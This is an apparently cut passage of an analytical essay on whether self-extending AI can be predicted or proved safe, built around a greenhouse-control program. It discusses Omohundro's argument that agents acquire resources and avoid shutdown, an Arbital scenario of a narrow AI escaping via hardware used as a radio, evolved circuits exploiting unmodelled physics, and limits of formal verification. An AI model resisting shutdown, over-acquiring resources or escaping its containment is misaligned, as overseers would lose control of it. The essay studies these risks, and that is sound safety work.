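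The sequences that require a complex predictor are also practically impossible to compute. One short, fixed predictor can learn any sequence generated by a program that, from some point on, produces each *n*th symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. It uses the exhaustive search that Hibbard later adapted. For an agent that could really exist, the difficulty is therefore finding enough time to run a predictor, and making the predictor more complex may not help.

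### Whether a lesser intelligence can predict a greater one

Another argument relies on intelligence instead of computing power. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to predict precisely and consistently which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals. To prove that a superintelligence is unpredictable, he supposes that a person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person. Yampolskiy links this to Vinge's principle that a lower intelligence cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one.

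The step from predicting decisions to being equally intelligent is doubtful. Anyone who has the code and enough hardware can run it and read off the decisions without understanding them. A beginner with an exact copy of a chess program, run under identical conditions, can announce each move before the program plays it. The beginner and the computer could be counted as a single player that is as good as the program, but this no longer contradicts the definition of a superintelligence, which requires only that it be smarter than any person. At most, Yampolskiy's proof applies to people who have to work out the decisions in their heads. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the result as proved but not rigorously, and question the definition of "superhuman".

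Yampolskiy also gives a practical example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Its developers knew it would try to win, but not which move it would make on each turn. Because they had the code and the machine, they could have found the move by running a second machine in the same way, but they had no quick way to find it without doing that.

The reply that anyone can run the code also depends on the predictor having enough hardware to finish in time. If an agent has acquired most of the available computers, nobody else may be able to run a copy fast enough. Yampolskiy's conclusion about exact actions would then be correct in practice, but an equally large computer running a very stupid program could be just as hard to predict.

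He still accepts that statistical forecasts can be better than chance and that we can usually predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. They found that some processes with no shortcut for predicting individual cells are predictable on a larger scale.

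Unpredictability does not rule out safety in every sense of the word, though Yampolskiy concludes that it makes completely safe AI impossible. If the program can't get round the grower's cut-off switch, the switch makes the heater safe without anyone having to predict what the program will do. The proof about the doubling program also did not involve running it, although Yampolskiy quotes a remark by Rahwan and Cebrian that there are fundamental limits on verifying that a piece of code will always behave as desired unless we execute it.

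### An agent that reads the forecast

A predictor can have the code and plenty of computing power and still be unable to publish a correct forecast. Suppose the greenhouse program controls a small lamp. At noon, it reads the grower's forecast for the lamp and switches it off if she has published "on" and on if she has published "off", so either forecast will be wrong.

The grower can still predict the lamp's state if she keeps her prediction private. She publishes "on" and writes "off" on a piece of paper that she leaves in a drawer. Once she has chosen what to publish, the code determines the lamp's state, so her private prediction is correct. A faster computer would not help her publish a correct prediction.

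The sequence that Legg builds from a predictor makes that predictor wrong in a similar way, but the program generating it contains a copy of the predictor, so it doesn't need to read a forecast. To do this, an agent would need the predictor's code and data, and enough computing power to finish the calculation before it had to act. More resources could therefore make an agent harder to predict even if its aims stayed the same. The first-day laptop may have been too slow to run the grower's forecasting software, but forty servers might be fast enough, and then the program could work out her forecast even if she kept it in a drawer. If the grower tried to anticipate this by simulating the program, her simulation would have to include the program's simulation of her, and so on. If both had a time limit, whichever could complete the other's calculation first would have the advantage. She could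 keep the program from making her wrong every time by tossing a coin to choose her forecast, but she would then be right only half the time.

Some agents react to forecasts in ways that still allow a correct one. Suppose the program reads the grower's forecast of tomorrow's electricity use, then uses half that amount plus 10 kilowatt-hours. A forecast of 20 kilowatt-hours will be correct, because half of 20 plus 10 is 20. No forecast of the lamp's state can be correct in this way, but the grower can safely publish the statement that at noon the lamp will be in the opposite state to the one she forecasts. This will be true every day as long as the lamp rule stays in the code, even if the program reads the statement.

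## New physical capabilities and incomplete knowledge of physics

The grower's statement that the lamp will do the opposite of her forecast is reliable only while the bulb works. If the bulb has burned out and she forecasts that the lamp will be off, the program gives the command to switch it on, as a reader of the code would expect, but the lamp stays dark. The code determines the program's commands, but their effects depend on bulbs, cables and physical laws, which are not in the file.

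This is a small worry with a bulb, but it grows when the program orders equipment that works by a physical effect the program's designers don't know about.

### From commands to temperatures

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a world-model, one can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. Verifying anything about outcomes also requires a description of how the outputs affect the world.

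The claim that the greenhouse never falls below 15 degrees depends on physical measurements as well as the code. Suppose the heater gives 3,000 watts, and the building loses 100 watts for every degree the inside is warmer than the outside. Running continuously, the heater can keep the inside 30 degrees warmer than the outside, so the claim is true as long as the night never gets colder than −15. The code shows only that the heater is on whenever the reading is below 18; the other facts come from measurement. If the workshop then cuts holes in the wall for the heat store's pipes, and the loss rises to 150 watts per degree, the heater can keep the inside only 20 degrees warmer, and the guarantee fails on any night colder than −5. The heat store might make up the shortfall, but a reader who doesn't know how it works can't count on that.

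The world-model in this example allows any outside temperature from −15 upwards rather than forecasting the weather, and the proof covers every temperature in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour the same way, because nobody can model it both accurately and intelligibly. The model would allow a set of possible behaviours, and the proof would have to hold for each of them.

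Even a claim about outputs depends on a small world-model, because it assumes that memory keeps what the program writes there. In many memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads certain rows can flip bits in neighbouring rows, a fault called Rowhammer. The greenhouse program stores its upper threshold, 20, as 00010100. If the third digit flips, the memory holds 00110100, which is 52, and the heater stays on until the reading passes 52 degrees. The proof about the text is still correct, but it assumes that the laptop's memory works, and that assumption is now false.

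### Two circuits that nobody designed

A reader can have a complete description of a device and still miss what makes it work. The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented at a conference in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he used an evolutionary search to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a grid of small logic cells, and a computer could set their functions and connections by writing bits into the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, and the 1,800 bits that described it were the circuit's source code.

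The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by putting out 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components off the chip, and many people thought the task impossible. A signal passes through one cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

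The search started from 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of parents chosen with a preference for high scores, with an average of 2.7 random mutations each. The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output, and after about 4,100, the last visible errors had disappeared. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

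Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to see which ones the circuit could do without. It needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could have influenced the output. One didn't send its result anywhere, yet fixing that result made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspected that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

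Anyone who had the 1,800 bits and the logical description of the cells would have concluded that the unconnected cells were irrelevant. Even on that one chip, the circuit's behaviour also depended on its position and temperature. When Thompson loaded the best string into a different corner, its score fell by about 7 per cent. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures during the search, but the output began to flicker outside that range, when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

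A few years later, Bird and Layzell described another search in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). They used ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, and aimed for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal of its own. Half of the 20 runs came within 1 per cent of the target frequency. When they swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent.

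Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which were stable enough over each test's two-millisecond sample to earn a good score. Nobody had given the search a radio receiver or an aerial, but the tracks of the printed circuit board served as the aerial. Some circuits stopped working when somebody unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, and others stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains.

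All the physics in these experiments was already in textbooks, but the experimenters didn't know which effects would matter. The search blindly kept whatever scored well, so a machine can exploit an effect without understanding it. The experiments are weaker evidence that such devices can never be analyzed. When Layzell added the oscilloscope to a simulation as a simple resistance, the simulated circuit worked. But a simulation of the 25 kHz oscillators failed to oscillate even when it included all the stray capacitance he expected to find.

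Engineers avoid these surprises by dividing a circuit into parts, limiting how the parts may interact, and synchronizing everything with a clock. If the grower made the workshop follow similar rules, she would understand its products much better. But she would also lose unusual designs, which are often more efficient, as Bird and Layzell say of their own circuits.

### A computer inside a simulated world

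Bird and Layzell also argue that it is practically impossible for a simulation to produce a truly new sensor, because the programmer has to decide in advance how the surroundings can affect the device. This argument fits simulations that come with a list of sensors. It fits less well when the programmer specifies only a low-level rule and everything larger follows from it, as in a toy model posted on the discussion site LessWrong in 2010 under the title *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*.

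The model's world is a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside it has more than two. Some much larger patterns work as computers. The rule is the world's entire physics, so a computer in this world can store a complete description of its physics.

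The computer in the model holds a description of the grid, including the computer itself. It searches for a proof that if its output register holds a certain value, the world will reach the goal. When it finds such a proof, it writes the value to the register and stops. The register controls two guns that fire small moving patterns, which can build other things when they collide. If the goal is an empty world, the computer looks for an output that erases everything, including itself. If the goal is to have as many blocks as possible in a finite world, it may break itself up for material.

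The model unexpectedly produces sensors. Suppose the world is empty apart from the computer and a rectangle containing an unknown, unchanging pattern, and the goal is to move that pattern 100 cells to the right without disturbing anything else. The computer cannot observe the rectangle, but it needs a single output that provably works for any pattern. A fixed series of shots that moves one pattern would generally wreck another, so the computer has to build something that finds out what is there. The post's examples are a slow-moving ship that senses the cell directly in front of it, or guns that shoot the pattern to pieces and a machine that studies the debris. Nobody could list these devices by reading the computer's code, but a reader could still predict that the pattern will end up 100 cells to the right if the search succeeds.

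The goal stays stable because it is part of the statement that the computer is trying to prove. The computer builds something, however different from itself, only if it has a proof that the result will satisfy that statement. The post concludes that as long as the world-model describes the world well, stable goals depend more on correct modelling, including the machine's model of itself, than on a deep theory of goal systems. One commenter pointed out that the model leaves a lot to the computer, which has to find both the plan and the proof and may need an enormous amount of time to do so.

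Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to the site, objected in the comments that the stability came from the post's setup, which defines the computer's action as the result of an undisturbed calculation. If a stray pattern hits the computer while it is working, the self-description its proof relies on is wrong. The author replied that any program needs some undisturbed time at the start, and that the computer's one action could be to build a better protected successor with the same goal. Nesov answered that the designers would then have to know that the first machine could build a good enough successor, since slight flaws could add up over a long series of successors. He added that nothing in the model protected the hardware in the meantime.

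The author accepted these points but held that perfectly known physics and a proof checker would solve the problem, because a theorem stays true however long the machine runs. The author conceded that physics nobody had allowed for might ruin the plan, as a malicious opponent would. Nesov thought that even known physics and a proof checker would not be enough, since a machine that cared only about keeping its proof intact might fill the world with problem-solving equipment and never do what people wanted. He was less worried about unknown physics, because a machine can start with a theory that covers all the possibilities, use observations to choose among them, and make the best decision it can under the remaining uncertainty.

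Observations can select the right value for a number nobody has measured yet, such as the heat loss through a new wall, but they can't select an effect that the theory leaves out. The same limit applies to the person who reads the first-day file.

### Facts that the predictor lacks

Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" if its predictor cannot survey its options. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, this can happen because the agent is smarter than the predictor, or because it is no smarter but searches among options that people are bad at considering, as Thompson's procedure did. In the strong form, the agent knows facts that the predictor doesn't, and uses them in plans that the predictor wouldn't recognise as good even after seeing them.

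For example, someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could understand a plan to lead river water through it, but not a drawing of an air conditioner. An air conditioner works because a gas heats up when a pump compresses it and cools when it expands, so the machine can release heat outdoors and absorb it indoors. A person who doesn't know this has no reason to expect the metal box in the drawing to cool anything.

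The grower is in the same position with the heat store. Suppose she runs an exact copy of her program with the same inputs and sees the order to the workshop, with all its drawings, an hour before the original sends it. She has predicted the program's exact action but still doesn't know that the device will store heat. AlphaGo was the opposite case, since people could predict that it would win but not which moves it would make. Having the code and a fast computer helps her predict actions, but no amount of either will give her a missing fact about physics.

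Arbital also explains why a narrow task is less of a safeguard than it looks. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the game. But if the computer running the player could use its transistors as a radio transmitter, the player might get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Bird and Layzell's circuits make this a little more plausible, though they only received signals, and the short-sighted search that produced them was free to rewire the hardware.

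An AI that is uncontainable in one area may not be uncontainable in every area. No chemist, however clever, can turn lead into gold with a chemical reaction, because chemical reactions don't change atomic nuclei. The grower can make a similar prediction about the heat store. If the program put 100 kilowatt-hours into it over the summer, the store can't return more than 100 in the winter unless it draws energy from somewhere else. She can predict this from conservation of energy without knowing how the device works.

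How fast an agent could discover new physics is a separate question, and there is little evidence on it. The short story *That Alien Message* imagines a civilisation inside a simulation that works out the physics of the outside world from a few pictures and escapes within three days of outside time, which is half a billion years for its members. The story claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. As fiction, it shows only what its author finds plausible, but it correctly states that each bit of observation can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits could at best single out one possibility among about a million equally likely ones. The story also criticises people's tendency to assume that any limit on learning must be a low one. But even its characters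 learn a great deal from the outside world's physics papers, which relied on experiments that someone had to do.

### When physics is revised

Ben Goertzel, who started the OpenCog project to build general AI, argued in a 2010 essay on the IEET website that real computers, unlike mathematical ones, obey physical laws, and that people's understanding of those laws sometimes changes radically. He concluded that a safety proof based on today's physics might lose its relevance at the next such change.

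Past revisions of physics have undermined earlier results less than this suggests. Relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, but for a car travelling at 30 metres a second, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by less than one part in 10¹³. An engineer's proof about the car still holds with a slightly wider error margin.

Other discoveries do invalidate old guarantees. In 1895 a physicist would have been confident that a photographic plate wrapped in thick black paper would stay unexposed. In 1896 Henri Becquerel found that uranium salts fogged such plates through the paper. The old claim still held for nearly every plate, since few were lying next to uranium. Such a guarantee can hold up for years if nobody is looking for exceptions. But an agent that has learnt about uranium and would gain from a fogged plate can produce the exception whenever it likes. Unknown physics could therefore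 have the same effect as malice, because an agent can deliberately exploit what the model leaves out.

One sensible response is to state the physical assumptions openly. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a LessWrong post, does this for a scheme in which an AI is to make a paperclip inside a box without affecting the world outside. A bomb destroys the contents of the box after an hour. After half an hour, a random process determines whether a helper the AI designed will run, and the AI incurs a penalty for any difference this outcome would make to its own forecast of the later world. The listed assumptions include that the AI cannot predict chaotic motion, such as that of the gas around the box, and that the AI obeys the laws of physics as people understand them.

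The consequences depend on which of these assumptions fails. If the AI is better at predicting chaos than its designers thought, it can foresee more of its own effects, so the penalty rises and it tends to do nothing. If it can use physics that its designers don't know, nothing in the scheme makes it more cautious, and the argument no longer applies.

### Systems that have to prove they are safe

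The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro take the opposite view to Goertzel's. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they call mathematical proof the most powerful tool people have for controlling advanced AI, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a given specification. Hardware would check the proof and would not run code without one. A DNA synthesizer would require a proof that a design was safe before producing it, and a drone would require one before taking off. The AI may write both the code and the proof, but not the checker, so nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof. Checking a proof is quick even if finding it took an enormous search. A checker for Metamath, a standard system of formal mathematics, takes 300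 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that no other approach will work. Gödel showed that a statement can be proved from a set of assumptions if it is true in every situation they allow. Since computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is right for a finite machine with a complete description, because an exhaustive search would produce either a violation or a proof that none exists. But nobody has a complete description of a lock or a DNA synthesiser. If the model of a lock omits a fact that its safety depends on, a safe lock may have no proof of safety, and an unsafe one may have a valid proof. One could prove from the logical description of Thompson's chip that the unconnected cells had no effect on the output, but they did affect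 it.

They are aware of the difficulty. Their list of unsolved problems includes bounding the error from treating a physical system as a computation, and proving that a device will detect every physically possible attempt to tamper with it.

Dalrymple and colleagues, among them Tegmark and Omohundro, define a "guaranteed safe" AI as one with three components: a world-model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. They grade world-models from level 0, where there is no model and the assumptions are implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the property must hold in every possible world, so no model is needed. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model that provably agrees with the fundamental laws of physics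 is at level 4. The claim that the doubling program prints only even numbers could reach level 5 as a claim about the program's logic, but no claim about the temperature of a greenhouse could.

They also answer Goertzel. Physics is unfinished, but its best theories appear to be completely accurate in certain domains, and effects such as those of quantum gravity seem irrelevant to present AI systems. The specification can therefore require the system to stay within the domain where the theories are known to be accurate. As with the rule about the bishop, it is enough to check each step. While the greenhouse is inside the domain, the theory correctly predicts the next step, so if the proof shows that every permitted step from inside ends inside, the greenhouse never leaves.

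Restricting a system to a specified domain is a good way to avoid surprises from unknown physics when people know the domain's boundaries. For example, a specification could limit a heat store to ordinary temperatures, pressures and materials, which would exclude many surprises. But a physicist in 1895 specifying the conditions under which wrapped photographic plates stay unexposed would have listed limits on light and heat, with no reason to mention uranium, because its ability to expose wrapped plates was only discovered in 1896.

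The strongest criticism of these plans concerns ordinary complexity more than undiscovered physics. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof is about symbols, so guarantees about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods. He added that the threats that worry people most involve systems too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this criticism, noting that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on details of human cells that people can learn only by observation.

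Their paper had already replied to the general objection that the world is too complex to model. A world-model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but it requires an estimate of ε. An engineer can estimate how often thermometers fail by testing a thousand of them, but nobody can estimate in that way how often an agent will discover an effect that the model leaves out.

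They also argue that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires an accurate model of the world. So if such an AI is possible, accurate enough models are possible too. This argument is weak because the AI and the verifier need different models. An agent that wants to defeat a lock has to understand only one way of opening it, while a verifier has to rule out every way. The AI's own model is also of no use to people who cannot read it or have no reason to trust it.

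Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues say that the objection applies to every approach, since any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world-model only makes them explicit. This is a strong reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write down enough of them to justify high confidence.

The busy beaver proof of 2025 shows how much work proof checkers can now handle, but it concerns abstract machines and needed no world-model. OpenAI's hacking test of July 2026 involved no such proof. It relied on a world-model consisting of one assumption, that each agent was working alone, which was false. Better theorem proving would not have corrected this assumption, because finding the error required someone to check the network.

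### A limit that holds for every program

Physical limits can also help the predictor, because they hold whatever code the AI runs. One is the minimum energy needed to erase information.

Picture a bit as a box holding a single gas molecule, with a partition down the middle. The molecule is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To reset the bit to 0 without knowing its value, we take out the partition and push the molecule into the left half with a piston. Halving the volume *V* of a one-molecule gas at a constant temperature *T* takes an amount of work

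*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*v*) d*v* = *kT* ln 2,

where the integral runs from *V*/2 to *V* and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The work ends up as heat in the surroundings. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that no method of erasing an unknown bit can do better. Erasing turns two possible states of the memory into one, which lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.

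At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One watt, or one joule a second, is therefore enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second. Self-modification can't raise this limit, which applies to the first-day greenhouse code, every successor, and anything the program downloads. A predictor can therefore rely on it without reading any code.

The limit is also very loose. If the forty servers draw 250 watts each, they could erase up to 3.5 × 10²⁴ bits a second, or about 10³² in a year. That is about five times Lloyd's estimate of the total number of operations computers had performed by the early 2000s. The limit also rises with power, and the program can buy more power. The grower can cap the total at the electricity meter only if the program has no other power supply.

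A new physical capability could open a further gap, because Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer can calculate without erasing any. An AND gate takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. When it gives 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, so the machine has lost information unless it keeps a record. A controlled-NOT gate keeps the first bit and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information, and Landauer's argument sets no minimum on the energy it uses. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can be done reversibly. The machine records its steps, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record without erasing it.

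Reversible computing needs extra memory and extra steps, and correcting errors still means erasing bits. But a predictor who used the figure of 3.5 × 10²⁰ to cap an agent's steps per watt would be assuming that every step erases a bit. That assumption is part of the world-model, and an agent that learnt to build good reversible hardware would make it false without breaking any law of physics. Lloyd's limit on speed would still apply, because it covers reversible operations too, but it is far too high to help the grower.

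## Predicting aims instead of actions

Physical limits apply to a program whatever its aims, so the grower can't use them to predict whether the forty servers will protect her seedlings or search for primes. To predict that, she needs to know the aims. If they stayed the same while the code, the equipment and the known physics all changed, someone who had found them in the first-day file would still know something useful two years later. Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2006 about whether anyone could prove that an AI's aims will last, and Hibbard joined the dispute in 2008.

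### Legg, Yudkowsky and Hibbard

Yudkowsky had set out his position in an online text, "Knowability of FAI" (Friendly AI). The debate took place on Legg's blog, where he had posted "Unprovability of Friendly AI" on 15 September 2006. According to Hibbard, Legg offered a proof of his claim that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would last.

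Hibbard's answer to Yudkowsky has four steps:

1. An AI's intentions exist only in some physical form, such as electric charges in memory chips.
2. To prove that the intentions will stay within some limit, one has to prove that the AI will keep their physical form within a corresponding limit.
3. Keeping it there is something the AI has to achieve in the physical world.
4. By Legg's result, nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world.

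He concludes that nobody can prove that the intentions will last either.

Legg's proof probably does not hold, although the evidence for this is thin. Nintil, a blog, reported in 2016 that Legg had once thought he had a sketch of a proof but that "in the end it wasn't solid", and gave no reason. In the comments, a reader who had seen the outline suggested a possible flaw. He understood Legg to argue that proving an AI both powerful and safe requires proving that it is powerful, which Gödel incompleteness rules out. But one can prove that an AI is safe if it is powerful without proving that it is powerful. The rule about the bishop is of this kind, since it holds however good the player is. The blog's author also pointed out that the sketch is separate from Legg's published theorem on prediction, which went through review.

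Part of Legg's conclusion holds even without his proof. The AI's code doesn't determine whether hail will break the greenhouse glass, so any proof that the seedlings will survive has to assume something about the weather. Legg's claim so far holds for unconditional proofs about the physical world, but not for conditional ones.

The claim that friendly AI is impossible in theory needs far more support than this. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's objection that such a claim covers every possible mind, including human minds, and some humans are nice. He also distinguishes between proving from stated axioms that something is impossible and merely feeling that one can't see a way to do it.

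Yudkowsky's distinction between intentions and achievements still applies. If hail breaks the glass and the seedlings die, the program has failed, but it may have been working to keep them alive the whole time. Someone could have predicted that aim correctly and still have wrongly expected the seedlings to live.

Hibbard is right that intentions have a physical form, and that any proof about them therefore needs a world-model. His argument fails where it uses Legg's claim, because a limit on proving achievements in general does not show that this one is unprovable. Keeping a few bits unchanged takes a much smaller world-model than keeping seedlings alive. Suppose the program stores its statement of aims in three chips, and once an hour it resets any bit that differs from the other two copies. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping within the hour, independently of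 the others, the chance that two or more copies of that bit flip in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹². For a statement of 1,000 bits, the chance of any such failure over two years is about 1 in 19,000. More copies would reduce it further. Yudkowsky had already allowed for such hardware errors in 2004.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently and that nothing else writes to the chips. Once the program rents servers, its aims are also stored in memory that the grower has never inspected, and a storage device that works by an unknown effect might fail in unknown ways. Hibbard's point therefore matters more as the program extends itself. A later version could also preserve all 1,000 bits without using them to decide what to do, so a proof has to cover how each version passes its aims to its successor.

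It also needs an exact statement of the intention. Goertzel and Pitt (2011), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubt that anyone can supply one for friendliness, given how long moral philosophers have struggled to formalise human morality. For this reason, and because physics is unfinished, they give up on guaranteeing friendliness and look for ways to make it more likely. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* adds that a proof of friendliness might contain a mistake, so even a finished proof leaves some probability that the AI is unsafe.

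### Approving a design without knowing its moves

Suppose the greenhouse program's planner compares 100 heating schedules every night and chooses the cheapest one that keeps the forecast temperature above 15 degrees. The program's search routine is evaluating a new planner that would compare 10,000. The routine can't determine which schedule the new planner would choose tonight without making all 10,000 comparisons, and if it could do that every night, the program wouldn't need the new planner. But the routine can check from the code that the new planner starts with the old planner's choice and replaces it only with a cheaper schedule that passes the same temperature test. According to the forecast, then, the new choice will never cost more than the old one.

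This is a small case of Vinge's principle. As applied to designers, the principle is that an agent building a more capable agent must usually approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. The designer may still know what the new agent will be searching for. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who argued in 1993 that nobody can reliably predict what will happen once machines are far more intelligent than people.

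Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, writes that he can predict that a stronger chess player will beat him, but not which moves the player will use to do it. AlphaGo later illustrated the same point. A programmer who wants a machine to play better than people do has to write a search for winning moves, and so can't predict which moves it will choose.

Chess ratings show how good such a forecast can be. In the Elo system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

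*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. But the ratings come from past games, so this forecast relies on observed behaviour as well as on knowledge of the aim. It also relies on the rules of chess, which neither player can extend. The greenhouse program may face a night so cold that no schedule works, and then its aim is a poor guide to the temperature.

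More heaters would make that less likely. Extra resources give the program more possible actions, which makes its next action harder to predict. But if its aim is to keep the greenhouse above 15 degrees, they also make it safer to predict that it will succeed.

Designers can trade predictable actions for predictable aims. A program with the instruction "run the heater from dusk to dawn" is easy to predict, but it will keep wasting fuel after a better way of heating appears. A program with the aim of keeping the plants warm at the lowest cost will change its methods as it learns. Yudkowsky's chapter makes the same distinction with an AI built to establish its designers' favourite political system because they believe that system will make people happy. Their decision combines a value judgement with a belief about results. If the AI receives only the decision, it can't correct it when the belief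 turns out to be false. If it receives the value judgement instead, nobody can say in advance which political system it will favour.

### Why agents with different aims would acquire resources

Some predictions hardly depend on which aim an agent has. Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with very different goals would behave alike in certain ways. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the argument as incentives to become more capable and to keep the same goals. Becoming more capable includes getting better hardware, better software and a better model of the world. The incentive to improve hardware gives the agent reason to use existing resources well, acquire more and avoid destruction, which would be the greatest loss of capacity.

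A program that keeps seedlings alive, one that searches for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture, and one that tries to increase a grower's bank balance could all do more with extra computing power and electricity, and none could do anything after being switched off. If each chooses the actions it expects to do most for its goal, each has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, although nobody gave it those goals.

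The argument assumes that the agent plans by comparing the expected effects of its actions. A thermostat has something like a goal, but it will never buy a second heater, because buying is not among the actions it compares. The gain from a resource must also exceed its cost. A program that minimises spending would rent a server for £5 a day if the server saved £8 of fuel a day, but not if it saved £3. Finally, the aim must not discourage acquisition, as it would if it included a large penalty for every new machine.

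The argument can still apply to a program with a modest aim. Suppose the program's only aim is to keep the greenhouse above 15 degrees until 1 March, and it estimates its probability of success at 0.999. If a spare generator would raise that to 0.9999 and the aim doesn't take money into account, the program will buy the generator. It may then buy another. The aim specifies a temperature and an end date but doesn't limit the number of generators, so any limit would have to come from something else.

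This supports the third premise of the argument from self-extension, because an agent of this kind has no obvious point at which to stop extending itself. It also counts against the broad conclusion that nobody can predict anything about such an agent, since we can predict that it will seek more resources. That prediction is too rough for the grower to know whether the next purchase will be a server or a heat store, and it depends on her program being a planner, which she would have to check.

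Because the prediction applies to so many aims, seeing the predicted behaviour does little to show which aim a program has. Suppose a program that protects seedlings and one that searches for primes would each rent more servers with a probability of 0.95. If the neighbour thinks a program is equally likely to have either aim, learning that it has rented more servers should not change her estimate. She would need to see what the program uses the servers for, and much of that work might also serve either aim.

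Omohundro reasons that a system will analyse changes to itself carefully before making them, because altering its goals in the wrong way would be a disaster by its present standards. Its later self would act against its present goals for its entire future. Tegmark illustrates the intuition for keeping the same goals by asking whether you would accept a brain implant that made you cleverer if you knew it would also make you want to kill the people you love.

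Loosemore thinks that an AI whose designers meant it to be friendly, but whose goals would lead it to do harm, would immediately detect a logical contradiction in its design and modify itself to be safe. An intelligent system might well notice that its written goal differs from what its designers meant. But that would give it a reason to change only if it already aimed to do what they meant, and the designers would have to build in that aim successfully.

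Omohundro argues that an agent has a motive to protect its goals, but that doesn't mean it can. His argument covers only changes whose effect on its goals the agent can foresee, and an agent can misjudge a change. Tegmark also questions whether an agent would keep its goals, because people often change theirs as they learn, and he sees no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. He traces the problem to the incentive to build a better model of the world.

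### When new physics changes what an aim refers to

Tegmark gives the example of an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it tries to increase compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and finds that souls don't exist. The AI has made no mistake and its stored goal is intact, but it can no longer use that goal to choose what to do.

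Peter de Blanc studied this problem in 2011 under the name "ontological crisis" (an ontology here is a model's list of what exists). An agent states its goal in terms of one model of the world, replaces the model with a better one, and has to translate the goal before it can plan again. De Blanc treated both models as finite-state machines. His method is to look for the translation between their states that makes the two machines behave as similarly as possible, then give each new state the value of the old state or states that correspond to it.

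The greenhouse's heat store is a small example. In the program's old model, the store is either full, which has a value of 1, or empty, which has a value of 0. Drawing heat from a full store produces warm air and empties the store, while drawing from an empty one produces nothing. Charging always fills the store. The program then discovers that the store releases its heat in two portions, so it can also be half full. Drawing from a full store produces warm air and leaves it half full, and drawing again produces more warm air and empties it.

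To find the value of a half-full store, the program can label each of the three new states "full" or "empty" and count the mistakes the old model would then make:

| Label for the half-full store | The old model's mistake | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|
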